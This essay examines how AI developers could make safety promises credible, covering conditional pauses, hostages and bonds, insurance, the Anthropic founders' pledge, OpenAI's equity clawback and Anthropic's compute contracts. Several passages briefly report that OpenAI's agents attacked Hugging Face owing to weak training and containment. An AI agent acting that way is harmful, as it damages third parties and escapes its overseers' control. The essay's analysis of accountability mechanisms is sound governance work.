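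Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence of restraint because no accident had forced it, but a published threshold played little visible part even in that decision.

### Pausing only if rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, both leading companies have reserved the right to match a careless rival. By late 2026, on Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

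There is a good argument for this. Models that anyone can download trail the leading closed ones by only about four months, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer that stopped alone for a year would probably fall behind models that are free to download. If the danger is that criminals will use AI to design a weapon, stopping would also have prevented very little, because they could use another developer's model.

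That reasoning works less well for accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of how OpenAI had trained and contained them, and carelessness at another company wouldn't have reduced the damage. Every developer that runs poorly controlled agents adds to the total damage. A promise to keep one's own agents contained therefore has value even if nobody else makes it, and a developer has much less excuse for making it depend on rivals.

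Developers can pause alone for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic each did so in August without waiting for the other, and neither lost its competitive position. The developers' claim that they cannot pause alone must be about longer pauses.

Anthropic has made a long pause harder. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. A company with those bills can't stop selling better models for long, and each new contract increases what it would gain by breaking any promise to slow down. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), Anthropic also concedes in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School,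 told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could advance faster than safety.

A promise that depends on rivals can work, but it did so in the model by Han and colleagues because both sides signed before the race and any side that cheated lost speed. If every developer only announces that it would slow down once the others did, each can keep going and truthfully say that its condition hasn't been met.

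To judge a promise that depends on what rivals do, an outsider needs to know which rivals count, what they have to do, who decides that they have done it, and how soon the developer must then act. An outsider can't determine any of these from Anthropic's test of a "significant lead", as Semafor reported it. Developers in China make the questions harder to settle, because an American company may not accept a pause that excludes them and nobody yet has the right to inspect both sides. An agreement between rivals to hold back products may also conflict with competition law. To make its promise credible, a developer could sign a detailed agreement now that takes effect when a named list of competitors signs the same text. It would give up nothing while they refused, and it could no longer redefine the condition once they agreed.

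## Posting a bond or a hostage

A developer that signed such an agreement with its rivals would still need something to lose by breaking it. If customers won't leave and no court will act in time, the developer can post a bond or a hostage. A hostage works because its owner would lose something by forfeiting it, even if it is worthless to the holder.

### Why a buyer would volunteer a hostage

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) shows why a firm might voluntarily offer a hostage, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson 1985) gives a fuller version of the model. Williamson used algebra, but a few invented prices make the argument easier to follow.

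A buyer wants a part that a supplier can make in two ways. A general-purpose machine makes it for $60, and the supplier can put everything to other uses if the buyer cancels. A special-purpose machine costs $15 that the supplier can't recover, and then makes the part for $20. The supplier has to choose a machine before anyone knows what the part will be worth to the buyer, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. Once the buyer learns the value, it confirms the order or cancels. Many suppliers compete for the work, so each expects only to break even.

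If one company owned both businesses, it would buy the special machine and make the part whenever it was worth more than $20, because the $15 would already have been spent. On average it would gain $17. Williamson asked how close two separate firms could come to that.

In his first contract, the buyer pays for the special equipment and lends it to the lowest bidder. This works for something like a stamping die, which the buyer can take back and hand to another supplier. It fails when the equipment is fixed in place or when the investment is in training.

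In the second, the supplier buys the special machine and gets paid only if the buyer confirms. The supplier has to charge $50, because the buyer then confirms half the time, and a $30 margin earned half the time just covers the $15. But the buyer now cancels whenever the part is worth between $20 and $50, even though making it would cost only $20.

In the third contract, the buyer also posts a $15 hostage, which goes to the supplier if the buyer cancels, and the price falls to $35. The supplier earns $15 above its running costs if the order goes ahead and keeps the $15 hostage if it doesn't, so it recovers its investment either way. A buyer who finds the part is worth only $25 still buys it, because buying loses $10 and canceling would lose $15. The buyer therefore cancels only when the part is worth less than $20, just as a single company would.

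| Arrangement | Price | Buyer orders if the part is worth more than | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose machine | $60 | $60 | $8.00 |
| Special machine, no hostage | $50 | $50 | $12.50 |
| Special machine, hostage worth $15 to the buyer and nothing to the supplier | $40 | $25 | $13.13 |
| Special machine, $15 in cash | $35 | $20 | $17.00 |

The hostage has to be worth as much as the specialized investment. If it were smaller, the buyer would cancel too often and the supplier would raise its price. If it were larger, the buyer would take parts worth less than they cost to make.

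Because suppliers break even in every row, the buyer gets the whole benefit of posting the hostage. Williamson uses this to answer the complaint that strong firms extort hostages from weak ones. A buyer that refuses to post one can't expect the low price.

One set of economics exam notes dismisses the argument because a holder will keep or return a hostage depending on which is more profitable at the time. The objection is fair if the holder decides alone. The supplier would rather keep the $15 and sell the part too, so the buyer needs a rule or an outsider to ensure its money is returned.

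### Oil companies that supplied each other

Rivals can avoid the problem of returning a hostage if each keeps its own. Williamson's example comes from Canadian oil refining. Under an agreement signed in 1963, Imperial Oil supplied Shell with fuel in the Maritime provinces, and Shell supplied Imperial in Montreal. A government study published in 1981 described the arrangement as a way to restrict competition. It quoted a Gulf Oil document, according to which the industry accepted a company "who has paid his ante", meaning one that had invested in refining and distribution.

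Williamson thought the ante could be a hostage. Refineries are much cheaper to run at large scale, so it made sense for one company to supply both companies in each region. But the supplier then had to build a bigger refinery than its own customers needed, and if the other company stopped buying, the supplier could sell the extra output only at distress prices. A cash bond from the buyer would have covered that risk but might have tempted the supplier to find an excuse to keep the money. In an exchange, each company built extra capacity for the other without handing anything over.

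The exchange also gave each side a reason to keep buying. Suppose each company can make a barrel for $10 and sells it to the other for $20. If a barrel is worth only $19 in the buyer's region, a company that only bought would refuse it. A company in an exchange loses $1 on the barrel it buys but makes $10 on the barrel it sells, so it keeps buying. Both companies will want to continue as long as a barrel is worth more than $10, provided demand in the two regions rises and falls together.

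A company whose refinery is nearly full depends less on the exchange and loses little by ending it. In 1972 Imperial renewed the agreement only after adding a price penalty if Shell grew faster than normal in the Maritimes and restricting Shell's purchases from others. Williamson suggests that such terms stopped either side from outgrowing the deal, but he concedes that they could also divide up a market. He reinterpreted the study's documents and did not test his account against prices, so the exchanges illustrate mutual hostages well but are only modest evidence that the companies saw them that way.

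### A hostage game and its experiments

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, models the problem as a game. An employer decides whether to train an employee, who can then stay or take the new skills to another firm. Suppose each gets 10 without training and 20 if the employee is trained and stays. If he is trained and leaves, he gets 40 and the employer gets nothing. He would leave, so the employer doesn't train him and both end up with 10.

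Suppose the employee first posts something that he loses if he leaves. If it is worth more than 20 to him, the difference between 40 and 20, he prefers to stay. The employer can see this, and both get 20. This is Ardley's calculation from earlier, with certain detection and no reputation to lose.

Raub then adds accidents to the example. If an employee who means to stay falls ill one time in ten and loses the hostage anyway, the hostage must be worth a little over 22, because keeping his word no longer saves it for certain. It also can't be worth more than 100, or the employee would lose more to illness, on average, than the 10 he gains from the training. So if an honest firm could forfeit a bond by accident, the bond can be too large as well as too small.

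A hostage can also be evidence of the intentions of the person posting it. Buying a house near the office is a smaller sacrifice for an employee who plans to stay than for one who expects an offer from another city. The employer can therefore treat the purchase as a sign that the employee plans to stay, even if it wouldn't stop someone determined to leave.

Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, tested a game-theoretic model of hostages in several experiments, and the results supported the model's predictions. Keren and Raub (1993), in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, ran experiments based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. In a review of this and later work, Raub reports that people trusted and cooperated noticeably more when the victim of a breach received the hostage, although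 who receives it makes no difference in his simplest model. Participants had far less at stake than a company would, so these experiments are better evidence that people respond to hostages than of how large a real one should be.

### Size, holder, recipient and trigger

The size of a bond depends on what the company would gain by breaking its promise, the chance that a breach could be proved, and the other losses a breach would bring, as Ardley's $8 billion bond showed. A fixed sum goes out of date as a business grows, so a designer can set the bond as a share of revenue and recalculate it every year. A bond that covers many promises also has to be topped up after a breach, because otherwise a company that has already lost it can break the other promises without forfeiting any more money.

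The other party to the deal is usually the worst holder of a hostage. Williamson describes several ways a supplier can seize a hostage in bad faith. It can provoke the buyer into canceling by withholding information or by doing only what the letter of the contract requires. It can claim to have bought the specialized machine when it spent less. It can also wait for something the contract didn't foresee and then haggle. The temptation is greatest if the supplier could use its machine to enter the buyer's business once it had the hostage.

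One protection is a hostage worth little to the holder. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and is better advised to send the ugly one. But in the third row of the table, where the buyer forfeits something useless to the supplier, the average gain falls from $17 to about $13, mostly because canceling destroys value that the supplier would otherwise have received. An employee who buys a house near work has a similar problem. The employer can't profit from seizing the house, but an employee who would lose money by moving is in a weak position if the employer breaks its promises.

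An independent escrow agent, such as a bank that releases the money only on an arbitrator's order, avoids much of this waste and protects the bond if the company becomes insolvent. A company that merely promises to pay a penalty, or keeps the money in its ordinary accounts, has not posted a bond, because its other creditors will claim the same cash if it fails.

Choosing who receives a forfeited bond is harder. Someone who stands to receive the money has a reason to watch closely, but also to make false accusations. Someone who gains nothing may not bother to claim it, or may accept a small payment to let the matter drop, as the third party in Schelling's house-buying bet could. If Ardley's bond went to a rival, the rival would examine every release, but it shouldn't decide whether Ardley had cheated. An arbitrator whose fee doesn't depend on the result can decide that, and the rules can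 bar everyone from waiving the penalty.

The event that triggers forfeiture needs to be something an arbitrator can check. Ardley's bond was so large partly because the company could call a new model an update. Ardley's contract could define a new model by the computing power used in training. It could also reverse the burden of proof, so that Ardley forfeits the bond unless the evaluator certifies the release.

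A strict trigger makes a cheat more likely to lose its bond, but an honest firm can lose its bond too. Suppose Ardley faces a 10 percent chance of losing its bond even if it keeps its word, perhaps because the evaluator makes a mistake. Breaking its promise would then raise that chance by only 40 percentage points, to 50 percent, so the bond would have to be $10 billion instead of $8 billion to deter a breach. Keeping the promise would cost Ardley $1 billion on average.

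### Bonds for Texas oil drillers

Many American oil wells belong to small firms with one or a few wells, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. If such a firm contaminates groundwater, it can go bankrupt and leave the bill to others, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. F is then large on paper, but the firm will never pay most of it.

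In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Until then, many could pay a small annual fee instead. The standard bond was $25,000 for a firm with up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99 and $250,000 for 100 or more. Insurers based each firm's premium on its finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association.

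Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the effect of requiring drillers to post bonds. Small firms substantially improved their environmental records and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some expensive drilling stopped, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. In a 2014 working paper, he reported that about 6 percent of producers left the industry almost at once, mainly small firms with poor records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent.

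The bonds had a surprisingly large effect for their size. A firm with 50 wells had to post only $1,000 per well, while plugging a well can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The bonds probably worked because insurers screened the drillers. A careless firm had to pay a higher premium or couldn't find an insurer, whereas a careful one got its bond cheaply. Raub's signaling model relies on the same difference in cost.

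A small bond doesn't cover the damage, even if it helps with screening. Engineering Inc.'s *Is U.S. shale facing an 'unmitigated disaster'?* reports environmentalists' complaint that no regulator demands the full cost of cleanup in advance. One of them argued that many companies would already be unprofitable if they had to count that cost. Wyoming accepts a single $100,000 bond for many wells and asks for more money on idle wells when a company looks to be in trouble, but by then the company may not have it. An environmental lawyer quoted in the article said that states come first in line in bankruptcy, which helps only if the company has assets left.

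### The extra interest Enel paid

Some firms back their climate targets with sustainability-linked bonds. If the issuer misses its target, the only penalty is the extra interest it owes.

Enel, Italy's largest power company, sold the first well-known bond of this type in 2019 and met the bond's target for renewable energy. It tied later bonds to its carbon emissions. Its target for 2023 was at most 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour generated, but it emitted 160. Enel blamed the energy crisis. The Italian government had told coal plants to generate more power after Russia cut gas supplies.

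Enel's excuse for missing the target made no difference to the penalty. The interest rate rose by a quarter of a percentage point on roughly €10 billion of bonds, or about €25 million a year. The trigger worked well because it was a published number with a date. Nobody had to sue, and Enel couldn't let the target disappear, as 320 of the companies in Jiang and colleagues' study did. The press covered the miss widely, probably because Enel now owed investors extra interest.

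But the penalty was too small to make a power company rebuild its plants. Enel's ordinary profit in 2023 was about €6.5 billion, so a year of extra interest cost it less than a day and a half of profit. Greece's main power company, PPC, had missed a similar target a year earlier and paid an extra half a percentage point in interest.

The usual penalty for missing the target on a sustainability-linked bond is a quarter of a percentage point in extra interest. In *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (2022), Kölbel and Lambillon compared these bonds with similar ordinary ones and estimated that issuers saved about 0.29 percentage points a year in interest because investors liked the environmental promise. On that estimate, the average issuer could miss its target and still pay less than on an ordinary bond. This is one early estimate from a young market, and the saving may not have lasted. *Structural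 Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a 2022 World Bank paper by ul Haq and Doumbia, describes further weaknesses. Some issuers set the target date late in the bond's life, so the higher rate applies to only a few payments. Others can repay the bond early and avoid the penalty.

### What AI developers have put at risk

No AI developer appears to have posted money that it would forfeit if it broke a safety promise. Neither the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind nor their pledges to the White House include such a bond.

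In Williamson's model, a buyer posts a hostage because the supplier offers a lower price in return, and Enel's investors likewise accepted less interest. Nobody offers an AI developer a similar benefit, so developers may have little reason to post a bond. The people who would benefit most from a credible promise to delay a dangerous model are mostly not the developer's customers, who may prefer to have the model sooner. A government could offer developers something in return, for example by speeding up approvals for those that post a bond, or by buying only from them.

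People have proposed or made several commitments that resemble bonds.

#### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI developers promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustration, a company would give nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

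World output is about $120 trillion, so the first payment would be due once annual profit passed $120 billion, well above even Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. A company with $2 trillion in annual profit would give away about $171 billion, or 9 percent.

The clause is mainly a plan for sharing wealth, with the advantage that companies can sign while the cost still seems remote. It does little to make safety promises credible, because a company pays the same whether it kept them or not. It shrinks the gain from cutting corners and the future profit at stake by the same proportion. If the 20 percent rate applied to Ardley, the bond it needed would fall only from $8 billion to $6.4 billion. In the racing model by Han and colleagues, taking a fifth of a very large prize would change almost nothing, since the risk levels at which developers cut corners don't depend on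 the size of the prize.

The clause would act more like a bond if its rate rose after a proven breach. This version would tie up no cash today, but a company that failed commercially would pay nothing.

#### Compulsory insurance

The Texas rule is the obvious precedent for making AI developers insure against the harm they cause. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for such a requirement. He also wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, because no one could collect damages after the worst ones. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is the sort of case he has in mind.

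Insurance would have the most effect on small developers, as it did on small drillers. Anthropic, by contrast, has enough cash to pay for any ordinary accident itself. In Texas, production moved to larger firms with better records. A similar shift in AI might not make anyone safer, because the worst known incidents of 2026 involved the largest companies.

Insurers also know much less about AI than they knew about oil wells. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person told the paper the true figure was much lower. Either amount is small compared with the harm that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Some insurers have sought to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

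Even unlimited insurance covers damage, not broken promises, so if Ardley released its model without clearance and nothing went wrong, no one would have a claim. To enforce the promise, the insurer would have to make clearance a condition of the policy and check that Ardley had obtained it. Once a policy is in force, the insurer also pays damages that would otherwise have deterred the developer, so the deterrent comes mostly from premiums and the insurer's right to refuse cover.

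#### The Anthropic founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in the company's share-listing documents to dedicate 80 percent of their personal Anthropic equity to charitable causes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The pledged shares are worth about $120 billion at the offer price.

The pledge probably makes money a weaker motive for the founders. If Anthropic gained $15 billion in value by breaking a promise, they would keep only a fifth of their share of the gain. But they would also bear only a fifth of their usual loss if the breach later destroyed the company's reputation. And a founder who cares about the charities may see a higher share price as a reason to go ahead. The pledge can't serve as a bond, because the charities don't forfeit their shares if Anthropic breaks its word.

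The founders could turn part of their pledge into a bond by handing some of the pledged shares to a trustee now, with instructions that someone else would choose the charities if an arbitrator found a breach. A bond of $8 billion would take less than 7 percent of the pledged shares. The money would still go to good causes, and nobody outside the founders' circle would need to be paid to stay silent or be honest. The bond would deter less than its face value suggests, because founders differ in how much they care about choosing the charities. But the loss would fall on the people who control most of the votes, whereas the loss from a bond posted by the company would fall largely on other shareholders.

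### The hostage OpenAI held over its staff

The AI industry has produced one large and effective hostage, but it secured the silence of employees rather than a promise by a developer. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and to keep the agreement itself secret, or they could lose units they had already earned. For many of them, the units were worth far more than their salaries.

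Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. He said he had expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth by refusing. After Vox reported on the terms, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause allowing it should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI that power. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

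OpenAI's arrangement met almost none of the requirements for a fair hostage. The company held the units, decided whether a departing employee had met its conditions, and could cancel the units to the benefit of its remaining owners. Employees had earned the units before they learned of the condition, so they never agreed to post them and could not have bargained for anything in return. The threat still worked on most people without OpenAI ever carrying it out, because the amount was large and the company could act alone, without proving anything in court.

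Putting departing employees' equity at risk also made OpenAI's other promises harder to check. Outsiders depended on employees to learn that the superalignment team was short of computing power, but a former employee who could lose most of their savings by speaking had a strong reason to say nothing. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its promises could guarantee in its contracts that employees keep their equity whatever they tell an evaluator or a regulator.

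## Writing the promise into contracts with investors, buyers and suppliers

Employees could rely on a guarantee like that because each could sue if the company broke it, and would gain by winning. A contract protects only people who are able and willing to sue on it. Tolland's patients have no contract with the company. The clinics do, but a clinic loses very little when an insurer reads its patients' files, so a court would award it little and most clinics wouldn't bother to sue. American and English law both let a contract give outsiders such as the patients a right to sue, but companies usually add a clause ruling that out.

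One way to judge whether a contract makes a promise credible is to ask what the other party would gain by enforcing it, and what that party would accept in return for not enforcing it. WhatsApp, DeepMind and OpenAI all negotiated terms meant to protect their missions when they sold themselves, or a large stake, to a much bigger company.

### What WhatsApp's founders could claim

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp for $19 billion in February 2014. WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, disliked advertising and had promised users that the service would carry no ads. They took part of the price in shares that vested over four years. If Facebook began "implementing monetization initiatives" without their consent, all their remaining shares would vest at once.

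This term was weaker than it looked. Facebook owed the founders those shares anyway if they stayed, so if the shares vested early, it lost little except the founders' services. The number of unvested shares fell with each instalment and would reach zero in November 2018. A founder who won his claim would have received only his shares, and Facebook could still have run the advertisements.

Acton told Forbes in 2018 that he tried to use the term when he left in September 2017. Facebook wanted to show targeted advertisements in WhatsApp. He had suggested charging heavy users a fraction of a cent per message instead, but Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, replied that this wouldn't scale. When he asked for his remaining shares, Facebook's lawyers answered that the company was only exploring ways to make money, not implementing them. Acton didn't want to sign the nondisclosure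 agreement that came with a proposed settlement, and he gave up about $850 million. Koum announced his departure the next spring. The Wall Street Journal estimated that the two men gave up a combined $1.3 billion by leaving early.

Facebook announced in 2018 that it would put ads in WhatsApp, then shelved the plan in early 2020. The first ads appeared in June 2025, in a tab separate from private chats. By then the founders' contract term had not applied for more than six years, so it can't explain most of the delay. Facebook probably worried about driving users to other messaging apps.

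### DeepMind's conditions

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders insisted that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that it set up an ethics board. According to a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, the two sides also signed an agreement that would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the ethics board's control. That control right would be far stronger than anything WhatsApp's founders had. But Google never published the agreement or the names of the board's members. The board reportedly met only once, in 2015. Elon Musk, who reportedly attended, helped found OpenAI as a competitor later that year.

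DeepMind's founders then spent years asking Google for more autonomy. They proposed a separate legal structure of the kind that nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. By then DeepMind had very little to bargain with. Its founders had already sold their shares, and it had lost £477 million in 2019, the year Google's parent wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its own AI research group.

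Time reported in 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to stop working with military organizations. Google replied that its contracts complied with its AI principles. Six months later, it deleted the weapons pledge from those principles. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders who had negotiated the 2014 conditions, co-wrote the post defending the change.

Because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke them. But the people best placed to enforce them had become Google executives, who would have had to sue their own employer over a promise that mostly benefited strangers. Hassabis may also have sincerely changed his mind, in which case he would no longer have wanted to enforce the promise.

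### OpenAI's profit cap and the AGI clause

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a company in 2019 to raise money. It capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap. The nonprofit was the only party with a reason to defend the cap, but its board also ran the company that needed the investors' money. Press reports in 2023 said that OpenAI had agreed to raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would make it about six times higher after ten years.

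Another term excluded OpenAI's most powerful technology from its largest investor's license. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license only "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI later explained on its website that the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's license would not cover AGI. Willison (2026) traces the term through the companies' announcements and press reports in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

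OpenAI's public definition of AGI is too vague for a contract worth billions, so in 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more precise one. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, a total of about $100 billion. WIRED reported in 2025 that Microsoft also had to agree that OpenAI had met this test. The new definition made the clause protect Microsoft, which would lose its license only after OpenAI had technology capable of earning Microsoft its maximum profits.

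OpenAI dropped the profit cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. After the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new company in place of its claim on all profits above the cap. That same month, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was better than a test that either side could dispute, but much less now depended on the result. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft could lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, though that access would expire in 2030 anyway.

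On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged, but two months later they removed both. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would have a non-exclusive license through 2032, and that OpenAI would keep paying it a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder (*OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*) both interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause.

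In return, OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon had recently said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted at a dispute over that deal without going to court. The AGI clause had become something to trade, like the bet in Schelling's example, which its holder could be paid to waive. The agreement didn't need the signature of anyone whose only interest was keeping AGI out of commercial hands.

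The old clause was flawed, though, because it gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early to escape an expensive partner, and Microsoft a reason to deny indefinitely that AGI had been reached. Fixed dates are easy to check, but they protect only the two companies.

### Money that depended on dropping the cap

While those terms were weakening, OpenAI signed others that pushed it to change its structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The investors could turn their money into debt, at 9 percent interest according to Axios, if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company and remove the profit cap within two years. OpenAI would then have owed about $7.8 billion.

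In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Keeping the cap until January 2026 could therefore have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion in new money, and the repayment would have followed nine months later.

Unlike the mission-protecting terms, these conditions set dates and a sum, and the investors could use them without proving anything about OpenAI's motives. OpenAI finished restructuring in late October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. That timing is only moderate evidence that the contracts caused the change, because OpenAI's leaders wanted it anyway. The investors may not have wanted their money back, since the company's value was rising fast, and SoftBank went ahead even after OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it had dropped its plan to end the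 nonprofit's control. Their threat still gave OpenAI's leaders a strong argument against anyone who wanted to keep the cap.

### Computing bills that continue through a pause

Anthropic's suppliers have an even clearer interest in enforcing their contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, in its amended prospectus of November 10. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

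Some of this is avoidable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) found that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total carried conditions or rights to terminate, which leaves about $680 billion without them. The $417 billion mentioned earlier came from a press count that used a narrower definition. The contracts also differ in how easily Anthropic could leave them. The figures below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* and Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). Observer's figures, for Broadcom and SpaceX, come from Reuters' account of an earlier draft.

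| Supplier | Commitment | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Mostly can't cancel |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Pays the minimum anyway |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Pays the shortfall; can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Pays the minimum anyway |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | Can mostly cancel with 90 days' notice |

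Bills that Anthropic must pay whether or not it pauses raise the net cost of pausing, because a pause no longer saves that money. Ardley's $6 billion gain was the $12 billion in sales it would lose by pausing, minus the $6 billion it would save, mostly on computing. If Ardley has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, pausing would cost it close to $12 billion, and at a 50 percent chance of being caught, the bond it needs rises from $8 billion to $20 billion.

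Pausing training costs less than pausing releases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more than it could supply, so if it stopped a training run, it could sell much of the freed capacity, at least until its models began to look old. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic did delay training a powerful model because of security concerns. The pause lasted a month, according to a Hindustan Times headline, which is short enough for the existing models to keep selling.

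The pressure grows as suppliers deliver more computing capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, compared with sales running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

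Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive if growth stalled. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of chip rent in notes instead of cash, at 9 percent interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom may be able to convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full amount, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest, and conversion would give Broadcom shares worth about $7.4 billion more than the notes, at other shareholders' expense. Google can also tie part of its funding to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't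 work out how long a pause would cause it to miss them.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing, including the extra shares its underwriters could buy, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Together with the cash it held in September, that is about three and a half times the next year's obligations. Amodei has said that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. Anthropic could therefore survive a pause of several months. But its obligations average almost $120 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, and a pause of a year or two then could threaten the company. As the Stuart loans showed, an organization whose survival is threatened stops caring much about its reputation.

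These contracts don't forbid Anthropic to pause, and they may be good business, since a developer that doesn't book chips early may not get any. But Anthropic could have bargained for a right to defer deliveries during a safety pause, and it already has something close to that with SpaceX. According to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, so leaving would cost Anthropic less than $4 billion. Other suppliers would presumably charge more for such a right, and the price a developer was willing to pay would be a fair measure of how seriously it takes its promise to pause.

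### Investors without votes

Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders, which could give them another way to push for faster releases. Anthropic limits this by giving them nonvoting shares, called Class N, which earn the same profits as ordinary Class A stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N holders as mainly strategic business partners.

Amazon and Google are among the largest outside holders of Anthropic, with 14.6 and 13.4 percent after the listing, according to Zinner. Amazon has no board seat and can't send an observer. Mint reported that Amazon had agreed to cap its stake at 12 percent, which doesn't match Zinner's figure unless the cap counts shares Anthropic has yet to issue.

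Anthropic's Class N shares let a partner invest without control. OpenAI also has Class N shares, but they carry the power to choose the company's directors and are held only by its foundation, which is supposed to put the mission first.

Withholding votes from a company that sells chips makes sense, because it gains when Anthropic trains more models and would probably vote that way. But the protection is limited, because Class N stock generally becomes voting Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, and because the founders' 50.1 percent of the votes already prevents outsiders from winning most shareholder decisions. The restriction would matter more if the founders lost that majority.

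Denying suppliers a vote also leaves their other powers intact. Zinner points out that their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent, although he has no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to press for anything. Amazon could make a pause expensive without a vote by asking for the money it was owed. Having no vote also prevents a partner from voting to defend a company's mission, as well as from voting to abandon it.

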